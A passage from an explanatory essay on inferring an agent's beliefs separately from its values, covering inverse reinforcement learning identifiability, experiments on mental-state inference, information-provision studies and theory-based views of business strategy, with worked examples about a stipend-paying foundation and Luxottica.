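To see which ones, it helps to add a third explanation of the trustees' behaviour. An observer can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it:

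r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

Here that gives about −0.37 for paying and −1.17 for keeping the money. Under these rewards, the exponentials in the formula for V add up to 1, so V is zero in every state. Since no state is worth more than another, the agent chooses by immediate reward alone, which reproduces the 69%. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants only to do what it does.

The logarithm is one member of a large family of rewards that lead to the same policy. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state. Replacing r(s, a) with

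r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) × p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

pays the agent an expected bonus for the state it is about to enter and takes the bonus back when it leaves. Over time the bonuses cancel, except for the one attached to the first state, which the agent can't change. Choosing h = V produces the logarithm. But the cancellation works only for the transition probabilities in the formula. If those change, the different rewards in the family can lead to different behaviour.

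The table applies this to the foundation. It gives the probability that the trustees pay stipends under each explanation, before and after three changes.

| Situation | Value 5, believed effect 0.4 | Value 10, believed effect 0.2 | Rewards equal to log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Stipends cost 1 more | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Stipends stop working, and the trustees know it | 27% | 27% | 69% |
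| New evidence convinces the trustees that the effect is 0.3 | 59% | 85% | 69% |

An observer can use any of the three explanations to predict the effect of a higher cost. To predict what happens when stipends stop working, the observer must know that the trustees pay them to raise attendance, but not how confident the trustees are that stipends work or how much they care about attendance. The observer needs to separate the trustees' beliefs from their values only when the trustees are about to learn something that replaces their old belief.

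Errors of the third kind occur in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk by imitating an expert. With one method, the learned reward included facts about how the ant's body moved, and the ant failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a second method, which separates the reward from a term like h, the ant learned to crawl instead. Fu and colleagues prove that the second method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only if the result of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. The foundation's case meets neither condition, because its stipends have uncertain effects and cost money.

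### How people infer what others know or want

People routinely infer both beliefs and values from what others do. Jern and Kemp's *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* gives the example of a friend who suggests visiting the art museum on a Monday, when it is closed. He may not know that the museum closes on Mondays, or he may have forgotten what day it is. If he then turns down a museum that is open but farther away and more expensive, he may dislike the journey, the price or the museum.

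To test how people make such inferences, Jern and Kemp designed a game with three shapes. In each round, a machine puts two different shapes in Boxes 1 and 2, and a player chooses a shape for Box 3. The player earns points for every pair of boxes whose shapes differ, so the best choice is the shape the machine has left out. In the first experiment, the player used one of three cards, which hid both of the machine's boxes, only Box 1, or neither. Fifteen undergraduates saw the results of ten rounds, one at a time, and after each round rated how likely the player was to have used each card.

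In the language of influence diagrams, the students had to work out which information links ran into the player's decision. A player who sees both boxes always picks the missing shape. One who sees only Box 2 picks it half the time, and one who sees neither picks it a third of the time, if players choose at random between options that look equally good. After three rounds in which all the shapes differ, the probability that the player could see everything is therefore

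1 / (1 + (1/2)³ + (1/3)³) ≈ 0.86,

when all three cards are equally likely beforehand. A single match with Box 1 rules this out, and a match with Box 2 leaves only the card that hides both boxes.

In the second experiment, the player could see both boxes, but a card determined which shapes counted towards the score. The students and two more participants had to infer what the player valued. Jern and Kemp compared the ratings with the predictions of four models. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the ratings.

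| Model | What the player knows | What the player values |
|---|---|---|
| Player makes the best choice | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Player picks each option in proportion to its expected points | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Observer only rules out impossible cards | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Observer looks for statistical links, with no assumption that the player has a goal | 0.86 | 0 |

The last model estimated fairly well what a player could see, since a player's choices depend statistically on the boxes in view. It could not estimate what the player valued, because choices carry no information about utility without a rule connecting the two. The students also allowed for mistakes by the player. In one record, the player matched Box 2 only once. Under the best-choice model, this proved that both boxes were hidden. Several students explained that this might have been a mistake, and their average rating was less certain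 than the model's.

These are small samples and a very simple game, but the fit is close. The students did not have to separate knowledge from values, however, because they knew from the instructions which of the two was in question. Jern and Kemp used the same kinds of record in both experiments, and their best model makes identical predictions in the two, because a player who cannot see Box 1 behaves just like a player who doesn't care about it. If the students had not known which version of the game was being played, they could not have told these players apart, however many rounds they saw. The experiments also concern what a player can see, which is simpler than what a player believes about causes.

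Later models infer a person's beliefs and desires together. Rawat and Rust mention one from 2017, in which Chris Baker and colleagues treat the person as a planner whose beliefs may be false. Such models need a detailed account of how the person's surroundings work and how the person plans.

### Predicting actions without recovering beliefs

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, train a neural network to infer beliefs and desires instead of writing that account by hand. The agents are simulated pedestrians, and the researchers know their true beliefs and desires because they programmed them. The pedestrians move among 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes. Each has lasting preferences and may falsely believe that up to five of the places are closed. On each walk, a pedestrian picks a category, chooses a place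 in that category that it believes is open, and takes close to the shortest route there.

The network's input is ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and which places he thinks are open, then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path. Doering and colleagues trained it on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with the true preferences and beliefs as labels. They do not claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify preferences and beliefs, and records of real people contain no such labels.

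Halfway along the path, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a guess based on how often the pedestrian had visited each place. Given the whole path, it reached 56%, and it did about as well on pedestrians who were not in its training data. A hand-built Bayesian model that included how the pedestrians choose their routes scored 35% halfway and 93% with the whole path.

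The network was much worse at identifying false beliefs. It correctly inferred whether a pedestrian thought a place was open or closed 76% of the time, but always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian thinks more than five of the 24 places are closed. A better measure is the F1 score, which was 33%. It combines precision (the share of places flagged as closed that the pedestrian really thought were closed) and recall (the share of places the pedestrian thought were closed that the network flagged). If precision and recall were equal, the network would find a third of the false beliefs and be wrong about two thirds of the places it flagged.

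Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates to see whether its predictions changed as they should. Replacing the estimated preferences with those typical of another category raised that category's predicted probability by 14 to 15 percentage points on average, and by about 33 to 34 points with artificial preferences for that category alone. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian who thinks a place is closed never goes there, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

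In a stricter test, they put the simulated pedestrian himself in the edited state of mind and used the simulator to generate a new destination. The network's top-ranked destination matched the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the conditions. The simulator's destination was among the network's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, which is better than chance but far from reliable for predicting what the pedestrian would do with different beliefs.

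They then removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs and retrained the rest. The retrained network's accuracy in predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's, for both familiar and new pedestrians. The path already shows where someone is heading, and pedestrians believed so few places were closed that ignoring beliefs reduces accuracy very little.

Testing a method on new data does not solve this problem if the data come from the same circumstances. The three explanations of the foundation's stipends would predict next year's choices equally well, as they did last year's, so an observer could not choose between them by comparing their predictions. The pedestrians are an easier case because the researchers could look up what each one believed. An observer of real people who knew only their destinations could not tell from the networks' scores that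 one network estimated beliefs and the other did not.

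## Which further observations separate a belief from a value?

Under account B, the trustees want only learning and think stipends are the best way to promote it, while under account V, they pay mainly to get children into school. To tell the two accounts apart, an observer needs a choice that they predict differently.

### Offering the end itself

Suppose a donor offers the foundation another programme at the same cost, one that makes every child learn, written do(L = 1), but leaves the chance of attending at 0.5, the same as with teacher training. Under account B, the new programme has an expected utility of 1.00, against 0.60 for stipends, so the trustees switch. Under account V, its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, against 0.68 for stipends, so they keep paying stipends.

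If an offer sets the suspected end directly, the agent can judge it without relying on beliefs about how to reach that end. The trustees don't need a theory of how children learn, because they only compare a certain result with what they expect from stipends.

Real trustees sometimes slip, so we'll assume noisy rationality with a precision of 10. The probability that they choose stipends over an alternative is then

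1 / (1 + e^(−10D)),

where D is the expected utility of stipends minus that of the alternative. The original choice of stipends over training had a probability of 0.73 under account B and 0.82 under account V. If the observer thought the accounts equally likely beforehand, that choice raises the probability of V only to 0.53. Keeping the stipends when learning is on offer has a probability of 0.018 under B and 0.57 under V. On that observation alone, the probability of V rises to

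0.57 / (0.57 + 0.018) ≈ 0.97.

If the trustees took the offer, the evidence would be weaker, because trustees of type V are nearly indifferent and would take it 43% of the time. The probability of B would rise only to 0.70. The observer can improve the test by making the offer less attractive to type V trustees. If the children learned from tutors at home and only 20% attended school, the offer would be worth 0.44 under V, and accepting it would raise the probability of B to 0.92.

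The figure of 0.97 also depends on there being only two accounts. Trustees with V's values and B's beliefs would expect 0.74 from stipends, and would keep them with probability 0.71. If the observer gives this combination the same prior probability as the others, its posterior probability is 0.55 and V's is 0.44. The observer is then almost certain that the trustees want attendance, but still doesn't know what they believe about learning.

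The trustees must also believe the donor. If they care only about learning but think the programme has less than a 60% chance of working, they will keep the stipends, and the observer will wrongly conclude that they value attendance.

Nobody can carry out do(L = 1), but experimenters have run a similar test on the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player cannot refuse, so the proposer's beliefs about refusal no longer matter. Of Manski's six types, the three selfish ones would offer nothing and the three fair-minded ones would offer half. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, found that the outcomes of the two games differed significantly when players were paid, even when the money was doubled, and concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

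The difference between ultimatum and dictator offers shows that beliefs about refusal affect offers, but it does not show that proposers are selfish. One of Manski's fair-minded types offers two thirds in the ultimatum game for fear of refusal, and would offer half in the dictator game. The observer has to look at the dictator offer itself to learn what a proposer values.

### Changing a belief or blocking a path

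The observer could instead give the trustees credible information about one causal link. Suppose a large trial shows that children learn with probability 0.4 under stipends and 0.6 under training. Trustees of type V already believed this, so they carry on. Trustees of type B now adopt these probabilities, so they should switch to training.

Another test is to block a path. If a strike stops all learning under either programme, trustees who want only learning have no reason to prefer one to the other, while trustees of type V still prefer stipends, by 0.56 to 0.35. The table compares the tests, each starting from equal probabilities.

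| Test | Chance of choosing stipends: B / V | Probability of V if they choose stipends | Probability of B if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Learning secured, attendance at 0.5 | 0.018 / 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Learning secured, attendance at 0.2 | 0.018 / 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Information about learning | 0.12 / 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Learning blocked | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

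Blocking is a fairly weak test here because type B trustees are indifferent and still choose stipends half the time. It would work better if the trustees could also keep the money. The test assumes that the trustees expect the strike to affect only learning.

The information test assumes that the trustees accept the result, change their minds about that link alone, and don't change what they want. Researchers can check whether the trustees accept the result by asking what they believe before and after seeing it. In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) asked students what they believed about different subjects, gave them the true population figures, and recorded how their beliefs changed.

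An invented example shows why the change is useful. A student expects to earn $30,000 a year more with a degree in economics than with one in history, and gives herself a 50% chance of choosing economics. After seeing the true figures, she expects only $20,000 more and lowers the chance to 40%. The logarithm of her odds has fallen by 0.41 for a $10,000 change. Any fixed taste for a subject affects both answers equally, so it cancels out of this difference. If each further $10,000 has the same effect, she would choose economics only 23% of the time if the pay were equal, so she prefers history as a subject, which the original 50% did not show.

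Wiswall and Zafar estimated that expected earnings and perceived ability affected real students' choice of subject, but that differences in taste were the dominant factor. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, recommend measuring how far people update, and warn of experimenter demand effects, in which people give the response they think the researcher wants. A foundation that hopes for a grant from the people who ran the trial might also give the response it thinks they want.

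### Asking for beliefs

Manski argues that economists should ask people for their subjective probabilities and combine the answers with data on choices. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, describe the advantage using a model of saving and retirement, in which someone who saves little may be impatient or may expect a generous state pension. If a survey asks how large a pension people expect, researchers can estimate their patience under weaker assumptions.

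The question has to be about an intervention. Jeff Dominitz and Manski asked school students in Wisconsin what they would earn at 30 and 40 if they had only a high school diploma, and if they had a bachelor's degree. They deliberately gave no reason why a student would end up with either. If they had begun with "suppose you choose to go to college", a student might have imagined having the ability or ambition that leads people to choose it. The answer would then be closer to P(earnings | college) than to P(earnings | do(college)). Manski is not certain that the students understood the distinction. For the foundation, one could ask what attendance would be if the terms of a bequest forced it to pay stipends.

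Reported beliefs can help separate a belief from a value even when they are far from the truth. In surveys that Manski describes, American workers in 1994 estimated their chance of being burgled in the next year. The average estimate was 16% for men and 17% for women, but in the following year's survey 5% of men and 3% of women reported a burglary. If men buy locks because of these beliefs, an observer who assumed they believed the 5% rate would overestimate how much they mind burglary by a factor of about three. The same respondents were close to the truth about their chance of losing health insurance, so the observer cannot apply one correction to every belief.

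Knowing the trustees' beliefs does not always reveal their values. If they report account B's beliefs, they expect stipends to be better for both attendance and learning, so they would pay stipends whatever weight they put on each. If they report account V's beliefs, they must put a weight of at least 0.4 on attendance, as shown earlier. Their response to the offer of do(L = 1) can narrow the range of possible weights further. Trustees who report B's beliefs and refuse the offer must put a weight of at least 4/7 (about 0.57) on attendance.

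Some trustees may have no exact probability in mind. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* covers research that questions whether people have well-formed probabilistic expectations, and Manski suggests letting them give a range. Suppose the trustees put the probability that children learn at 0.3 to 0.5 under stipends and 0.6 under training. The observer can conclude only that the trustees give attendance a weight of at least 0.25.

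A survey also records beliefs at only one point in time. Koşar and O'Dea point out that researchers who predict a new policy's effects without modeling how people form expectations are assuming that those expectations will stay the same.

### Values from known probabilities

If the observer controls the probabilities and the agent knows them, choices can reveal values without any survey. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can put an agent in any environment with a given set of states. The agent gets a reward for each state it reaches, and always acts optimally. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

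1. Pair off the states, and let the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Keep the states it prefers and pair them off again, until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst state.
3. Change the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of the best state is 70%, the state in question is worth 70% of the way from worst to best.

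The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision. With eight states and a precision of one in a thousand, about sixteen experiments are enough. For the trustees, the states could be the four combinations of attendance and learning. Trustees of type V would choose a gamble over a child who attends but doesn't learn only if the gamble's chance of both attendance and learning were above 70%. Trustees of type B would take any gamble with some chance of learning.

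This recovers the rewards except for their zero point and unit, an ambiguity that Amin and Singh call representational. They call all other ambiguity experimental, because a better choice of environments can remove it.

Their maze example is more realistic because the experimenter can only move walls. An agent always takes a shortest route to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's value.

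When the choice of environments is limited, Amin and Singh recommend picking the one that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent behaved in the least informative way. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one. In their simulations, one of a hundred squares was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts with a single maze had an average maximum error above 5.

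### Two environments or several agents

Often an observer cannot design the environment but can watch it change. Let's return to the foundation that decides each year whether to pay stipends, and this time suppose the observer knows that stipends raise the chance of high attendance by 0.4, and that the trustees know it too. High attendance is worth v to them and the stipends cost them c, both unknown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the logarithm of their odds of paying is 0.9 × 0.4 × v − c. They pay 69% of the time, so

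0.36v − c = 0.8.

This fits v = 5 and c = 1, but also the mistaken answer from earlier, v = 0 and c = −0.8. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result for noisily rational agents. For any policy that uses every action and any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces both the policy and those values. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free.

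Now suppose floods damage the roads, and stipends raise the chance of high attendance by only 0.2. The trustees know this, and pay 48% of the time. The observer gets a second equation,

0.18v − c = −0.1,

and subtracting it from the first gives v = 5 and c = 1. An economic boom that raised attendance equally with and without stipends would not have helped, because the second equation would have been the same as the first.

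Cao and colleagues give a general condition for when two environments are enough. As we saw earlier, an observer can use any function h of the state to change the rewards without changing behaviour in one environment. Two environments are value-distinguishing if

h(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) = h₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) h₂(s′) for every s and a

holds only when h or h₂ is constant. The agent's policies in both environments then fix its rewards up to a constant. The unit is not arbitrary here, because the known amount of noise sets it. A different discount factor can take the place of a different environment. If the trustees became less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, they would pay half the time, and the observer would again find v = 5.

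Environments that are too similar meet the condition but are little use in practice. If the floods had reduced the effect of stipends only from 0.40 to 0.39, a one-percentage-point error in the estimated payment frequency could move the estimate of v from 5 to almost 0 or above 10. With a reduction to 0.2, the same error would change the estimate by about 0.3. Cao and colleagues warn that the reliability of the estimates depends mainly on this sensitivity.

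Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition so that a computer can easily check it. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors. With n states and two agents, the observer can identify the rewards up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. They extend the condition to any number of agents, provided they all have the same rewards. This is a strong assumption about two foundations, and Rolland and colleagues note that the observer could also watch a single agent whose environment changes over time.

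No number of agents is enough to identify their values if the state includes something no one can affect, such as the weather. The trustees may hate droughts or not mind them, but they behave the same either way because none of their choices affects droughts. For the same reason, many predictions can be made without resolving the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a windy grid and could not identify the rewards however many agents they observed. But after observing four agents, each facing a different pattern of winds, they could predict the best policy for any other pattern.

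They found a similar result in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, so the observer could not uniquely identify the rewards, but could still predict the firm's behaviour under larger productivity shocks. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly.

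Sometimes the observer can't get more data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, and calculating that error. If we know only that the trustees' weight on attendance is between 0.4 and 1, we should estimate 0.7, which is wrong by at most 0.3. That may be good enough for a rough description of the foundation, but not for predicting whether trustees with V's beliefs would accept do(L = 1), since they accept it if the weight is below 2/3.

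### When the agent misjudges the new environment

These theorems assume that the agent knows how each environment works. Rolland and colleagues allow for errors in the observer's estimates of the transition probabilities, but not in the agent's. The trustees may not have heard about the floods, or may underestimate the damage. The table shows what an observer would infer if the true effect of stipends fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and the observer assumed that the trustees knew this. The trustees' real values are v = 5 and c = 1 in every row.

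| Effect the trustees believe in after the floods | How often they pay | Inferred value of attendance | Inferred cost of stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 27% | 10 | 2.8 |

In the top row the trustees haven't noticed the change, so they behave as before. The observer concludes that they enjoy paying stipends and care nothing about attendance. In the bottom row the trustees overreact, so they seem to value attendance twice as much as they really do. In every row the inferred values fit the trustees' behaviour in both environments perfectly, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.

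A third environment might expose the error, but not if the trustees always make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that whenever the effect changes, their estimate moves only halfway from the old figure of 0.4 to the true one. Their behaviour will match that of well-informed trustees with v = 2.5 and c = 0.1 in every environment.

Asking the trustees what they believe would solve the problem if they answered accurately. Trustees who say that stipends now raise the chance of high attendance by 0.3 choose to pay them 59% of the time, so the second equation becomes 0.27v − c = 0.35. Solving it with the first equation gives v = 5 and c = 1.

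## How does an organisation's strategy fit this form?

The foundation's trustees have a small strategy. They pay stipends because they expect a chain of causes to end in something they want. Many charities write down such a chain as a theory of change, a diagram of boxes and arrows that links what the charity does to the good it hopes to achieve. Companies rarely draw their strategies this way, but those strategies usually have the same parts.

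### Turning a strategy into a causal model

Take an invented charity that vaccinates children in remote villages. It keeps a camp open on fixed days (C) and pays parents a small sum whenever they bring a child (G). According to its theory of change, open camps lead to first doses (V), payments bring parents back to complete the course (F), and children who complete it stay healthy (H). The charity also assumes that parents trust the camps (T). To write the equations we need two more outside variables, whether the parents would come back unpaid (R) and whether the child is exposed to the disease (D). If every variable is 0 or 1, the model is

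V = C × T
F = V × max(G, R)
H = 1 − D × (1 − F)

Suppose that 80% of parents trust the camps, 50% would come back without being paid, and 20% of children are exposed, all independently. The probability that a child stays healthy is then 0.80 if the charity does nothing, 0.88 if it only opens camps, and 0.96 if it also pays parents. Payments achieve nothing without camps, and a row of arrows would not show this.

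Half of the parents who trust the camps would come back without being paid, so paying them does not change whether their children complete the course. The charity's chart leaves this out because it only shows what happens when the charity acts. The last box, "healthy children", is not yet a utility function, because the charity still has to decide how much a healthy child is worth compared with the money, and whether it also values the payments because the parents are poor.

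*Theory-Driven Strategic Management Decisions* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro, 2024) uses the example of the Italian glasses maker Luxottica. Its founder, Leonardo Del Vecchio, first built the business by selling to people with poor eyesight and controlling the opticians who served them. In the early 1980s he began to think of glasses as a fashion accessory. If Luxottica could make stylish frames, he reasoned, a new market would appear in which customers chose for themselves and paid more. The company signed a licence with Armani and bought small sunglasses makers such as Persol. Later it acquired Ray-Ban and large chains of shops.

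| Part of the strategy | Part of the causal model | Charity | Luxottica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Intervention | Open camps and pay parents | Sign licences with fashion brands |
| Intermediate result | Variable | First dose, full course | Stylish frames, high demand |
| Assumption about what works | Equation | Paid parents come back | Stylish frames raise demand |
| Assumption about circumstances | Probability of a context | Most parents trust the camps | Glasses no longer carry a stigma |
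| Purpose | Utility | Healthy children | Profit, and perhaps more |

The two kinds of assumption go wrong in different ways. If parents in one village distrust the camps, the charity has misjudged the context there and may still do well elsewhere. But if payments do not bring parents back, the charity has the wrong equation, and the payments will probably fail in other villages too.

### Strategy as a firm's own theory

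A company can hardly profit from a causal model that everyone shares. If all buyers agreed on what an asset would earn, they would bid up its price until there was no profit left. Felin and Zenger (2017), in *The Theory-Based View*, therefore describe a strategy as a set of contrarian beliefs and a firm-specific theory of which problems to solve and how to organise the work of creating value. Other scholars attribute some firms' success to luck in their starting assets or to competitors' mistakes. Felin and Zenger find these explanations useful but think they do not account well for new strategies.

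In their view, a firm's theory also determines what the firm notices. A frog looks only for moving things of a certain size, so it can fail to recognise a motionless cricket as food. Managers likewise look for what their questions make relevant. Other glasses makers could see the same customers as Del Vecchio, but someone had to treat style as a variable before asking what it might cause. Firms' models can therefore differ in their variables as well as in their equations and probabilities. Halpern and Piermont's theorems, by contrast, start from a list of variables that the observer already knows.

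*Theory-Based Decisions* (2024), the introduction to a journal issue on this view, connects the view with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Pearl often uses the example of whether smoking causes cancer, which researchers answer from past data. A firm instead asks which interventions would create a market that does not exist yet. The introduction also claims that theories guide all economic decisions, even if the theories are implicit and shallow. This is hard to test, since one can always attribute an implicit theory to a firm afterwards. Success stories such as Luxottica's are weak evidence too, because companies whose contrarian beliefs were wrong seldom become case studies.

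### How a theory changes a probability

Camuffo and colleagues set out how a strategist builds such a theory.

1. Choose the attributes, which is their word for variables. Del Vecchio asks whether Luxottica can make and sell fashion glasses, and whether demand for them will be high. The possible answers give four states.
2. Choose the causal links. Del Vecchio believes that success in design makes high demand more likely.
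3. Assign probabilities that respect the links.

Let y be the chance that Luxottica can make fashion glasses, h₁ the chance of high demand if it can, and h₀ the chance of high demand if it cannot. Then

P(high demand) = y × h₁ + (1 − y) × h₀.

In the example, Del Vecchio is sure that y is 0.8 and h₀ is 0.5, but unsure about h₁. His theory requires only that h₁ is greater than h₀. If he considers every value between 0.5 and 1 equally likely, h₁ is 0.75 on average, and the probability of high demand is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Without the theory, h₁ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average and the probability of high demand would both be 0.5.

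The probability increases from 0.5 to 0.7 because Del Vecchio has ruled out the values of h₁ below 0.5, not because of any new evidence about the market. A competitor who thought stylish frames put buyers off would rule out the values above 0.5 and calculate a probability of 0.3.

Del Vecchio may also doubt his theory. If he gives it a probability of ω, and otherwise supposes that design makes no difference to demand, his overall probability of high demand is

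ω × 0.7 + (1 − ω) × 0.5,

which is 0.62 if ω is 0.6.

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, but Luxottica's decision depends on P(high demand | do(good design)). This probability would be lower than h₁ if, for example, a craze for Italian style drew designers to the company and also drew customers to the shops.

### Testing one theory against another

Luxottica's licence with Armani served as an experiment because it gave Luxottica information before the company committed itself. In Camuffo and colleagues' framework, a mild surprise changes only the estimates within the theory, while a surprise above some threshold also changes ω. Suppose the Armani frames sell slightly better than expected, and the average value of h₁ rises to 0.8. The overall probability of high demand then rises from 0.62 to 0.64. If sales are so good that ω also rises to 0.9, the overall probability rises to 0.72.

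Under Bayes' rule, even a mild surprise would usually change ω, because two hypotheses rarely predict a result equally well. But *Theory-Based Decisions* points out that Bayes' rule cannot deal with events nobody has thought of. The colonial governor's reserve beliefs, described earlier, were another way of handling such events.

The firm can also test its theory against a rival with different variables. Luxottica's rival theory concerned its traditional business, which eye surgery might shrink. Suppose each theory's desired result currently has a probability of 0.6, and a test of the fashion theory is equally likely to move its probability to 0.5 or 0.7. Luxottica can then choose the fashion theory if its probability rises and the rival if it falls, which gives an average probability of success of 0.65. If the test could move the probability to 0.3 or 0.9 instead, the average would be 0.75.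 More uncertain theories are therefore better to test, since the firm can drop them if the test goes badly. For the same reason, a firm may do well to test a theory that currently looks less plausible than its rival.

Camuffo and colleagues also claim that uncertain theories are superadditive, meaning that greater uncertainty about one theory increases the benefit of testing another uncertain one. This does not seem to hold in general. Suppose Luxottica can test two theories once each, at no cost, and then choose the better one. If each test is equally likely to lead to 0.5 or 0.7, the chosen theory averages 0.65. Making one theory more uncertain, so that its test leads to 0.3 or 0.9, raises the average to 0.75. Making the other theory equally uncertain leaves the average at 0.75, because the firm needs only one good theory.

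A firm that suspects it has overlooked something can run a deliberately biased experiment. For example, Luxottica could have tested its frames where they were most likely to sell, and given up the idea if they failed even there.

Camuffo and colleagues leave payoffs out at this stage because the firm still knows too little about how its actions would lead to profit. But a firm that compares only probabilities can choose badly. Of the 0.7 probability of high demand, 0.1 comes from the state in which Luxottica cannot make the glasses and only its competitors benefit, which leaves a 0.6 probability of high demand that Luxottica can supply. Suppose supplying it would earn Luxottica 100, while the traditional business has a 0.9 chance of staying strong and would then earn 40. The traditional business is more likely to succeed, but fashion has the higher expected profit, at 60 against 36.

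### The few choices that guide the others

Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines an organisation's strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all its other choices. In his model, several people each make one decision in a shared project, and each knows little about the others' decisions. Without guidance, they make decisions that are sensible separately but do not fit together. One of them, the strategist, can investigate some of the decisions at a cost and announce them to the rest. In an example with 1,000 decisions that all affect one another equally, she investigates at most six or seven, even if investigating is free.

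A causal model with values omits this coordination. Suppose the vaccination charity could do equally well by concentrating on infants or on schoolchildren, but the camp staff and the people who visit parents have to prepare for the same group. Both plans have the same expected utility, and neither team can tell from the model what the other will do. Announcing "infants" is therefore valuable even though infants are no better a choice. The announcement serves no purpose in a theory of change that treats the charity as a single agent, but a causal influence diagram can represent its role by giving each team its own decision node, with an information link from the announcement.

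Van den Steen also gives purposes a smaller role. He considers "maximise shareholder value" a poor strategic choice because employees already expect it, so it does not help them predict what their colleagues will do. In a causal model of the company, the same phrase could be the whole utility function. A decision about what not to do can be more strategic, since people often could not have guessed it. Irreversibility makes having a strategy more valuable, but it does not necessarily make a decision strategic. A company's largest commitment, such as a new factory, may therefore follow from its strategy and not be part of the core.

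### Purposes other than profit

Rindova and Martins (2018) argue in *From Values to Value* that some successful strategies come from the strategist's personal values, whereas economists commonly assume that firms maximise profit. Starbucks entered the coffee business when a few large companies dominated it and demand was falling, so Rindova and Martins doubt that economic reasoning alone explains the decision. Howard Schultz, its former chief executive, grew up poor and watched his father struggle to earn a living, especially after an injury. Schultz says this experience shaped his values, which Rindova and Martins see as the source of the company's idea of the coffee shop as a place for community and its generous benefits for part-time employees.

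This analysis relies on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental action, which is a means to an end, and value-rational action, which expresses a conviction. Suppose employee benefits cost a company 3 and save it 2 because fewer people leave. A company that cared only about profit would not offer them, but one that also valued fair treatment at 2 would. In a causal influence diagram, the value placed on fair treatment is shown as an arrow from benefits to utility that bypasses profit.

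The Starbucks case does not prove that such an arrow exists. The benefits may have paid for themselves, and people tell the story knowing that shareholders earned about 18,000% in the 25 years after the company went public. Schultz's values may have led him to a profitable plan that others had missed.

Rindova and Martins think that values direct a strategist's attention and change how he or she assesses markets and resources. If so, values affect which variables and links the strategist considers. That is a problem for any description that treats causal beliefs and values as separate, because a change in Schultz's values could also have changed his beliefs about what coffee shops can do.

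### Does it help to have an explicit theory?

The best evidence comes from trials that taught founders to treat their business ideas as theories. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, by Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, reports the first of these trials. Camuffo and co-authors published the final version in 2020. The trial followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year and collected data 16 times. Founders in both groups attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The treated founders also learned to build a framework for predicting how their idea would perform and to test its hypotheses rigorously, while the control group followed their intuitions. The treated start-ups earned more revenue and made more radical pivots, meaning changes to what they offered or whom they served. They also seemed more likely to abandon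 their projects, but the sample was too small to show this consistently.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial, run in Milan in 2016, with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. In all three new trials, the training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. The larger sample also gave a more precise estimate of the training's positive effect on performance. Treated firms were more likely to pivot once or twice, and less likely to never pivot or to pivot more than twice.

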